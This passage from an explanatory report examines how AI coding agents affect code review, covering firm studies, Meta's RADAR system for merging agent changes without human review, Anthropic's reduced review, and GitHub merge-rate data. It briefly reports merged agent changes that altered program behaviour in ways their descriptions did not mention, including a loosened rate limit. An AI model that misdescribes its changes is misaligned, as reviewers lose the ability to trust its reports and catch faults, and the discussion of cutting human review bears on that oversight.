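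The labels are imperfect, though. Of the 113 developers who appeared never to have used AI, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. AI use can also go unlabeled. At Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, one of the heaviest users of Claude Code had no code changes attributed to AI because they had turned off the line that credits it.

The firm's overall waiting times came back down, but pull requests that received a substantive review still took longer than before the surge. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge, a figure that later fell. For pull requests with a substantive review, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped substantive review.

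### What stable revert rates leave out

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which suggests the firm did not start merging large amounts of broken code, since its developers would have had to undo many of those changes. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence of quality because a team that checks less can merge bad code as easily as good code.

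He and colleagues also found that, in the week after a merge, pull request authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix if the merged pull request was AI-labelled than if it was not. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing an unusual number of faults. Together with the reverts, this makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely.

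The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate is stable. A team that reverts 2% of its pull requests reverts 20 out of 1,000 and 62 out of 3,100, so its customers may encounter about three times as many bad changes. The increase was smaller at He's firm, where reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

Revert rates also don't measure how serious a failure was. A revert for a misaligned button counts as much as one for a leak of customer data, and He and colleagues had no incident data, which would have shown the difference. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and code that works but is hard to maintain rarely does. Most of the firm's AI-written code was less than a year old when the study ended, so these problems had little time to appear.

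### Larger changes at Microsoft and Meta

He's firm was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied a much larger group, 16,223 Microsoft engineers, from February to December 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their weeks without it, adjusting for time spent in coding tools and web browsers. In the weeks of heaviest use, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests overall and 70% more that touched seven or more files, which are probably the hardest to review.

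Microsoft sells Copilot, but its researchers tested several other explanations for the result. Engineers' use of AI in Word or Teams didn't predict their pull requests, though it might have if they were simply more energetic in some weeks. When one engineer used Copilot, teammates' pull requests rose by only 1% to 2%, whereas a deadline driving the whole team should have produced a larger rise. These checks can't rule out that engineers used Copilot most in weeks when their tasks happened to suit it.

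Engineers also gave more reviews in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they weren't writing more code by neglecting their colleagues' work. This is mildly reassuring, but the number of reviews doesn't measure how thorough they were. Heilman and colleagues held coding and browsing time constant, so the engineers were writing and reviewing more pull requests in the same number of hours. Copilot may have freed time for reviewing, or each review may have become shorter.

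Houck's figures from Meta showed that developers submitted more and larger changes while reviews slowed. Coding agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### Merging without a human reviewer at Meta

Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which decides whether a change can skip human review. A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks:

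1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting, and agents without a good record on the same kind of task.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the agent's record and the part of the company, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes typically qualify.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.

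The change then merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. The default limit for code written by people is stricter, at the safest 5%. Some of those changes merge immediately and get a human review afterwards, while others need no human review.

Adams and colleagues reported that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

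RADAR was designed to pick the safest changes, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. For example, Meta's risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. The other 90% cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so their incident rate is less than a tenth of the flagged changes' rate, whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly assign changes of similar risk to RADAR or a person. The low incident rate does suggest that Meta can identify many changes that rarely do immediate damage, and skipping those would leave reviewers more time for dangerous ones.

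Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some harm, since developers can fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident. They also warn that people learn less about each other's code when they don't review it. They think the tradeoff is worthwhile for now because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but say it may not remain so as RADAR takes on more.

The RADAR paper reports, as one of its headline results, that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The paper may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long. The time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR.

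### How Anthropic reviews its own code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day that month and was merging over 30,000 a day as of September.

This twelvefold rise seems to compare an average with a peak. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Going from 2,500 to 17,000 is closer to a sevenfold increase, still large for four months. Anthropic also moved from pull requests to a new review system over the summer. If the new system encourages smaller changes, the count could have risen faster than the amount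 of code.

The count can be used to estimate how long it would take people to read all of these changes, but not how many they did read. At ten minutes each, 17,000 changes a day would take about 2,800 hours. If 1,000 engineers shared the work, each would spend nearly three hours a day on it, about as much as Google's developers spent reviewing code in a week in 2016. At half an hour per change, each would spend eight and a half hours a day. Anthropic could therefore have people look briefly at every change, but it would struggle to have them read all of them carefully.

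Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed code changes before they merge, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls review a bottleneck. *When AI builds itself* predicts that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it, and that their reviewing could then limit how fast AI develops. This gives AI developers a strong incentive to reduce human review.

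Once most changes to Claude Code were getting thorough reviews, the team behind it set out to find the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and colleagues, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how people now approve changes based on risk, after several layers of automatic checks. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, so a long review history no longer implies that a person spent much time on a change.

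Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Probably nobody had a complete mental model of most large programs before AI either. It matters more whether at least one person understands each important part, since someone may have to fix that part when the AI can't.

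The team's rule is a reasonable way to decide how closely to check for faults that quickly crash the program, but it is much less suited to security holes and tangled code. A team that keeps cutting review until incidents rise will also find out it has cut too far only after faulty code has merged, and at thousands of changes a day, that could be a lot of code.

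## From more code to more released software

A company can merge twice as many pull requests without releasing twice as much software, because one feature may take several pull requests and developers may rework or drop others before release. Two teams of economists have studied what the additional code led to, one inside hundreds of companies and the other on GitHub and in app stores.

### Hundreds of companies before and after

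*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data include code changes, calendars and tasks from Jira, where teams list their work. A Jira "issue" is a single task, such as stopping an online shop from charging tax twice. It counts as resolved once the finished code is live, so resolved issues are closer to what customers receive than pull requests are.

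Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted coding agents with firms that hadn't yet. They argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is plausible, but a firm that adopts agents may reorganise its teams at about the same time, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the reorganisation.

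The results changed between the August 2026 draft and a revision dated November 14. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), published in a software newsletter, summarises the revision. The German podcast episode *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026) gives the same numbers of firms and engineers for the revision.

| | August draft | November revision |
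|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Resolved issues | No clear change; a gain above 12% ruled out | 14% more, borderline significant |

The revision adds five months of data, and agents improved during that time, which may be why the effects grew. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain in finished work of more than 12%, but their November estimate is 14%. The claim that agents produce more code but no more software is therefore out of date, though the gain in finished work is still uncertain and much smaller than the gain in code. The number of pull requests per resolved issue rose by about 19% (1.357 ÷ 1.137 = 1.19).

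Teams could also have been resolving larger issues, in which case a simple count would understate the gain. For the August draft, Chen and Stratton used a machine-learning model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted agents.

### Why reviews slowed down

Woodruff reports that pull requests took 56% longer to get approved after firms adopted agents. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review took nearly 60% longer, and reviewers wrote 39% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton had already reported in an August draft that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that draft, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, while the size of pull requests stayed flat.

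The increase in pull requests alone could explain the longer wait. Suppose a senior engineer can review ten pull requests a week and six arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random, the average time to approval is 1 ÷ (10 − 6), or a quarter of a week. If 36% more pull requests arrive, the average rises to 1 ÷ (10 − 8.2), or more than half a week, even though the engineer is still keeping up.

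Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer in a similar position. The one senior engineer who could approve changes on the project looked at the junior's work about once a week. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix this quickly, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews at the firms in the study.

But a longer queue doesn't explain why reviewers ask for more changes once they start reading. They may be getting weaker drafts, especially if authors submit an agent's work without checking it. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects code quality as well as coding speed, so weaker drafts are possible. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which could mean that reviewers were sending the weak drafts back, or that the drafts were as good as before and reviewers had become stricter.

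Firms may have made their review rules stricter. In one of 21 interviews, an engineer said their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like that lengthens the wait for review because there are few senior engineers, and they may also hold the same draft to a higher standard. One account doesn't show how common such rules are. If firms introduced them at about the same time as the agents, difference-in-differences can't separate the effects of the two.

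Volume probably explains most of the waiting, while weaker drafts more likely explain the extra requests. The maintainers in METR's study accepted a smaller share of AI patches than of human ones, but the human patches had already been through review. A fairer comparison would have reviewers judge first drafts by people and by agents under the same approval rules, without knowing who or what wrote each one.

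Companies that sell engineering analytics have published conflicting figures on review times. According to *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks*, agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times longer for review than pull requests people write without AI. Platform Engineering (2026) reports that Jellyfish's own analysis found 24% faster cycle times in teams with high AI adoption, but Chen and Stratton found slower reviews in Jellyfish's data. The teams that use AI most may have been faster to begin with, or they may save more time writing code than they lose in review. Both companies have a commercial interest in convincing managers to measure these things, so their figures are weak evidence.

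### More comments at some firms, fewer at another

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers went the other way, silently approving a growing share of the pull requests they reviewed.

The amount of additional code is probably the main reason for the difference. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms they studied spent 43% more labour on review and 23% less on coding. Pull requests rose by 36%, so the firms seem to have moved enough effort into review to keep up. At He's company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company also had a target for merged pull requests, which gave engineers a reason not to hold up a colleague's work. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

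The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the average number of comments per pull request can rise even when reviewers approve more pull requests without comment. Suppose reviewers write two comments on each of five pull requests and approve another five without comment. Later, they write five comments on each of three and approve seven without comment. The average has risen from 1 comment to 1.5, although the number of pull requests with comments has fallen from five to three. At He's company too, the pull requests that reviewers did comment on took longer than before.

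Chen and Stratton also measured changes relative to firms without agents, whereas He's percentages are relative to one company's own past. If reviewers everywhere became less thorough, that would affect only He's figures. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found such a trend on GitHub. After agent activity began in 103 repositories, reviews by 669 developers became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way. Awan concludes that agents weren't the cause, though developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace.

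Chen and Stratton's data could help settle whether reviewers comment more when the volume of code rises by a third but stop commenting when it triples. If so, the firms whose output grew most should have the largest increase in approvals without comments.

### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

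The table shows how much each kind of tool raised different measures of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, smaller than most pull requests. A release is a numbered version of a program that the developer publishes.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,600% |
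| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The headline figure of 180% more commits adds up separate estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the full increase. It also averages each developer's own percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Among the most active quarter of developers, the sum is only about 90%.

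The 30% increase in releases excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves. Excluding agents from the commit count too leaves an increase of about 145%, which is still much larger.

Some of that gap may come from how Demirer and colleagues counted releases. They included only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, so they missed anyone who managed a first release thanks to AI. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that publishes on the first of every month will have twelve releases a year however much code it writes.

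A blog post also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) objects that programming isn't a linear process from lines of code to releases, since one commit routinely changes fifty files. But it accepts that the pattern suggests people are delaying the later stages.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, a factory with twice as many bicycle frames but the same number of wheels can't make any more bicycles. If σ is very large, one input can easily replace the other. They estimate that σ is about 0.25 for code and the human work that turns it into a release, which is close to the fixed proportions of the bicycle factory.

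The standard formula is:

*Y* = [*wX*^ρ + (1 − *w*)*H*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is total output, *X* is the output AI helps produce, *H* is human effort at the next stage, and *w* is the weight on *X*. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −0.75 ÷ 0.25, or −3.

As an illustration only, suppose *X* and *H* have equal weights and both start at 1. AI then raises *X* to 2.8, the equivalent of 180% more commits, while human effort stays the same:

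*Y* = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Total output rises by 24%. If *X* keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even an unlimited supply of code could raise total output by no more than 26%.

Demirer and colleagues' own estimate of *w* is 0.75, which would raise these figures to 52% and 59%. But they apply the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, and some of the gain is lost every time. With their numbers, a tool that only wrote lines of code could raise releases by at most about 9%. Autocomplete does only that, and it raised releases by 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later steps.

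Demirer and colleagues call their model "highly stylized". They fitted its two numbers to just five results for autocomplete and assumed that every step works the same way. Human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so 0.25 doesn't measure the review bottleneck alone.

The ceiling also applies only while human effort stays fixed, and firms can increase it by reassigning people. If human effort in the equal-weights illustration rose by 43%, as review labour did at Chen and Stratton's firms, total output would rise by 73% instead of 24%. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises managers to shift resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

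### Other causes of the shortfall

Weak demand could also limit what additional code achieves. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the coding agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's store recovered less strongly after years of decline. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps over their first three months was flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

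This evidence covers only newly launched apps, and ratings are an imperfect measure of use. The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for people to discover, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, faster code review wouldn't help much, because these apps have already passed any review they had.

Inside companies, slow decisions about what to build could matter as much as slow reviews. Writing and testing code takes about 25% to 35% of software development, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), and the rest includes meetings, working out requirements and review. If writing takes 30% of the time and AI makes it instant, the same staff can finish at most 43% more work (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). In a survey for *On to the Next Bottleneck*, by the investment firm Madrona, 57% of product and engineering leaders said the bottleneck had moved to review queues,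 and 49% named unclear specifications.

Slow reviews fit Chen and Stratton's results better than slow decisions do. If developers had been waiting to hear what to build, they should have had little to submit, but they opened 36% more pull requests. Some of these may have been small improvements not listed in Jira, which would increase the number of pull requests but not the number of resolved issues. It's also unclear whether the firms used the gain to employ fewer people. The August draft rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, though engineering staff could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

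Review is the best-supported explanation for the gap inside these firms, because it slowed after the agents arrived. But this doesn't prove that faster review would produce more software. To test that, a firm could give randomly chosen teams more time for review, then count the issues they resolve and the faults that customers report.

In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. The larger gain would require firms to find that much more software worth building. Woodruff worries that executives will see the difference between the two figures as a reason to cut review. A firm can shorten approval times either by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by letting more of them through unread.

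## Pull requests opened by coding agents on GitHub

Most companies keep their review records private, but anyone can read the pull requests of public projects on GitHub and see who opened, discussed and merged each one. Researchers have used these records to compare how projects treat pull requests from agents and from people. Most of these studies start from a dataset called AIDev.

### How researchers find agent pull requests

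*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the first version of the AIDev dataset, which contains 456,535 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex opened 90% of them, although it had come out only five weeks before the data end on June 22, 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a release with 932,791 pull requests, and *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a later snapshot with 2.7 million.

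Li and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor normally work on branches (separate copies of the code) whose names start with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search misses an agent's code when a developer renames the branch, deletes the line or copies the code into their own pull request.

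Some of the missed pull requests end up in the human comparison group. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human sample because bots or AI tools had written them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, counted 27,842 agent pull requests that didn't disclose the agent and 10,779 that did.

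### Merge rates and merge times

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with human ones from the same popular projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) gives newer figures, covering 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects up to November 2025.

| Author | Merged by June 2025 | Merged, leaving out those still open | Median time to merge | Merge rate in the July 2026 study |
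|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 83% | 3.9 hours | About 85% |
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 0.3 hours | 74% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 2.4 hours | 64% |
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 6.9 hours | 84% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 17.2 hours | 60% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 2.2 hours | 43% |

The second column of percentages is fairer because nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still undecided when the data ended. The figures for Claude Code are based on small samples, 101 pull requests in the first study and 219 in the second.

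The agents' rates in the last column come from a model that allows for differences between projects. In simplified form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + *u*

Here *p* is the chance that a project merges the pull request, β₀ is a baseline, β₁ depends on the agent, β₂ depends on how long the project has been using agents, and *u* is the project's tendency to merge. In the raw counts, projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's, but Claude Code ranks higher after the model's adjustments. Many of Codex's pull requests probably went to projects that merge almost everything. The adjusted gap between the two agents could still be due to chance.

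### Why merge rates mislead

Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who owns the project can merge the work immediately without asking anyone. In those cases, the merge rate measures only how often people keep work they requested themselves. Of the agent pull requests that popular projects eventually merged, 58% were merged within six minutes.

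Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so a person usually has to merge their work. This makes their merge rates look worse compared with those of people who can merge their own pull requests. Qi and colleagues examined five projects where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. The projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. But when they counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

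That count is a little unfair to people, because it also leaves out work that a colleague approved and the author then merged. Colleagues approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and projects merged about 95% of the approved ones in both groups. So about 33% of agents' pull requests and 51% of people's were merged after an approval, a gap less than half as large as the one between the raw rates.

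Code quality can't explain all of what remains. At crewAI, one of the five projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved the change within seven minutes.

Agents also do different kinds of work. Maintainers assign Copilot specific issues, whereas Devin can choose its own tasks, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). In the data from Li and colleagues, bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 27% of people's. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of people's. Projects merged 89% of Codex's documentation changes, which do little damage if they are wrong, so the large share of documentation raises Codex's overall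 merge rate.

Some failed attempts never reach GitHub. Copilot opens its pull request before it has done the work, so its bad attempts are on record, but someone who runs Claude Code on their own computer can delete a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Equally good agents can therefore have different merge rates. Suppose two agents each get 60 of 100 tasks right, and the project merges only the good attempts. If the first agent opens a pull request for every attempt, its merge rate is 60%. If the second agent's user throws away 30 of the 40 bad attempts, the project merges 60 out of 70, or 86%.

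Where the pull requests go can even reverse the comparison. In this invented example, both projects merge agents' work slightly less often than people's:

| | Human pull requests merged | Agent pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Small project with one owner | 95 of 100 (95%) | 273 of 300 (91%) |
| Large project with strict reviewers | 210 of 300 (70%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Both together | 305 of 400 (76%) | 339 of 400 (85%) |

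The agents' overall merge rate is nine points higher only because three-quarters of their pull requests went to the lenient project. The study of infrastructure code found the same reversal in real data. Projects merged 87% of the agent pull requests that did not disclose the agent and 79% of the human ones. But within the same project, and with size and a few other factors held equal, the merge rate was 4 points lower for undisclosed agent pull requests than for human ones, and 10 points lower for those that disclosed the agent.

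A merge also doesn't prove that the change works. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 agent changes that were meant to make programs faster. Projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged most of them accepted 84%. Adding tests made no detectable difference to acceptance. Qi and colleagues also ran 30 of the merged changes. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and 14 altered the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One changed a limit on how often each client could make requests, and when more than 1,024 clients were active, it let through clients that it should have held back. They chose changes that were easy to run, so the proportions may differ among other changes.

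### Who reviews the agents' work

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Only bots reviewed another 23%, and a person commented on the remaining 16%. They counted approvals without comments as no review, so people may have looked at more than 16% of the pull requests.

Human reviewers often give people's code no more attention than agents' code in the same projects. Where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones had comments from a human reviewer. With bot reviews included, 71% of agent pull requests and 65% of human ones received some kind of review.

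Human review of agents' work has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026 for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged every one of them without human review. By February 2026, 13% did. The share of all merged agent pull requests that had no review fell from over 50% to about 12%, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at about 14%.

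The fall doesn't show that anyone became more careful. Early users of agents may have been enthusiasts working on their own projects, and later users may have belonged to teams that already reviewed everything. The fall is also compatible with the evidence that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents, because more projects can start reviewing while each reviewer pays less attention.

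Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones by the type of change. Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the no-review rate for agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's work it ranged only from 8% to 14%. Worrying less about tests makes some sense because a bad test doesn't directly affect customers, but a test that passes whatever the code does can hide faults in every later change. Teams that read less code also rely more on their tests.

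Agarwal and colleagues also found that, on average, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40% of a project's agent pull requests and 22% of its human ones. For agent pull requests, this "author" is usually the developer who launched the agent. About two-thirds of agent pull requests got an independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but only a quarter did if the developer counts as the author. The share for human pull requests was 48%. Under GitHub's approval rule for Copilot's work, the developer counts as the author. That seems right for most purposes, because a developer who has misunderstood the problem will probably approve an agent's solution to the wrong problem.

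### Faster merges and longer discussions

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, though the difference was clear only for Copilot and Codex. Yet pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin received more comments than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

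Agent pull requests can merge faster than human ones and still get more comments on average, because they fall into two very different groups. Suppose that projects merge 60 out of 100 agent pull requests within minutes and without comment, and discuss the other 40 for a day, with six comments on each. The median time to merge is a few minutes, but the average number of comments is 2.4. If every human pull request takes four hours to merge and gets two comments, the agents' pull requests have a shorter median merge time but more comments on average. Real pull requests follow this pattern. Half of the agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues examined got no review comments, compared with 38% of the human ones. In Russo's data, most of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, but those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

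Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests. When people commented, they averaged 2.2 comments on an agent's pull request and 2.6 on a person's. Without the instructions to AI and other automated tools, these averages fall to about 1.4 and 2.4. Some of the extra rounds on agent pull requests may therefore be people getting the agent to finish its work, which takes time but isn't closer scrutiny.

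Sorting comments by account can overcount human comments, because some AI reviews are posted from people's accounts. At crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account that opened with a statement that a crew of AI agents had made the review.

### What reviewers object to

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used an AI model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' code by subject. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned whether the code did the right thing and how it did it. Another 14% were requests to simplify the code or remove redundant parts, 11% were about documentation and 10% were about style. A further 10% were requests for the agent to undo something, often a change it had no reason to make. Only 3% were about security.

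The rarer objections were more closely linked to rejection. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of merged ones. Problems with the build, the steps that turn source code into a working program, were the main theme in 3.1% of rejected pull requests and 1.6% of merged ones. Comments about tests were also slightly more common in rejected pull requests. Documentation was the main theme more often in merged pull requests (12.5%) than in rejected ones (6.4%), probably because reviewers don't bother to correct the documentation of a change they are about to reject.

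These differences are small and don't show that the objections caused the rejections. The AI model agreed with a human's label for only 79% of the comments in a test sample. Haider and Zimmermann also don't separate people's comments from those of bots, which write most of the review comments on agent pull requests.

Many rejections come without a stated reason. Qi and colleagues found none for 61% of the rejected pull requests meant to improve speed. One study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that most rejected agent pull requests had failed because they duplicated other work, broke the build or the tests, or were abandoned by reviewers, which an agent can do little about.

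### The cost to maintainers

Volunteers run many of these projects, and agents let a single contributor send them far more work. One developer in the first AIDev release opened 164 agent pull requests in three days, after opening 176 without agents in three years. If a volunteer spends half an hour on each pull request, whatever the outcome, they spend about 35 minutes per merged change at a merge rate of 85%, and about 70 minutes at Devin's adjusted rate of 43%.

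Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with code review experience how they decide whether AI-written code deserves their time. The respondents wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They didn't reject AI-written code on principle. People may be more generous in a survey than in practice, as the case of Devin's two deleted lines suggests.

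The surge in pull requests may also make it harder for less trusted newcomers to get their code merged. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This may be because their submissions got worse or because maintainers lost patience with strangers.

Of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, 118 had a policy on AI, according to another study that Rahman and colleagues cite. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Disclosure helps maintainers decide how closely to look, but it relies on contributors being honest, which may put them at a disadvantage. In the study of infrastructure code, agent pull requests that disclosed the agent did worse than those that didn't, even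 within the same project. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but contributors who notice the pattern have a reason not to disclose AI use.

Other projects have gone further. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. In January 2026, tldraw, which makes drawing software, decided to close outsiders' pull requests automatically. At the end of that month curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security holes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, many of them AI-generated. Bug reports, like pull requests, take time to review, and a volunteer may need hours to establish that a plausible report describes no real fault.

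### The case for accepting AI contributions

A ban on AI-assisted contributions keeps out good work as well as bad. In 2025 curl, which has also received poor AI-assisted work, fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent pull requests were mostly no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs. Bans are also hard to enforce because so many agent pull requests show no sign that an agent was involved, and they mainly stop contributors who disclose that they used one.

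Refusing all outside contributions is easier to enforce, and a project loses little code in the short run. Earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. The larger loss may come later, because some of these people would have become maintainers.

A good argument on the other side is that a maintainer who wants AI-written code can run an agent too, and will know better what to ask for. An outsider who only passes on an agent's output contributes little and gives the maintainer more code to check. But the outsider may, unlike the maintainer, have a computer on which the program fails, or a use for it that nobody had thought of. Instead of code, a project could ask outsiders for a clear description of the fault and a test that fails because of it, then have its own agent write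 the fix.

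## Churn, duplication and defects after the merge

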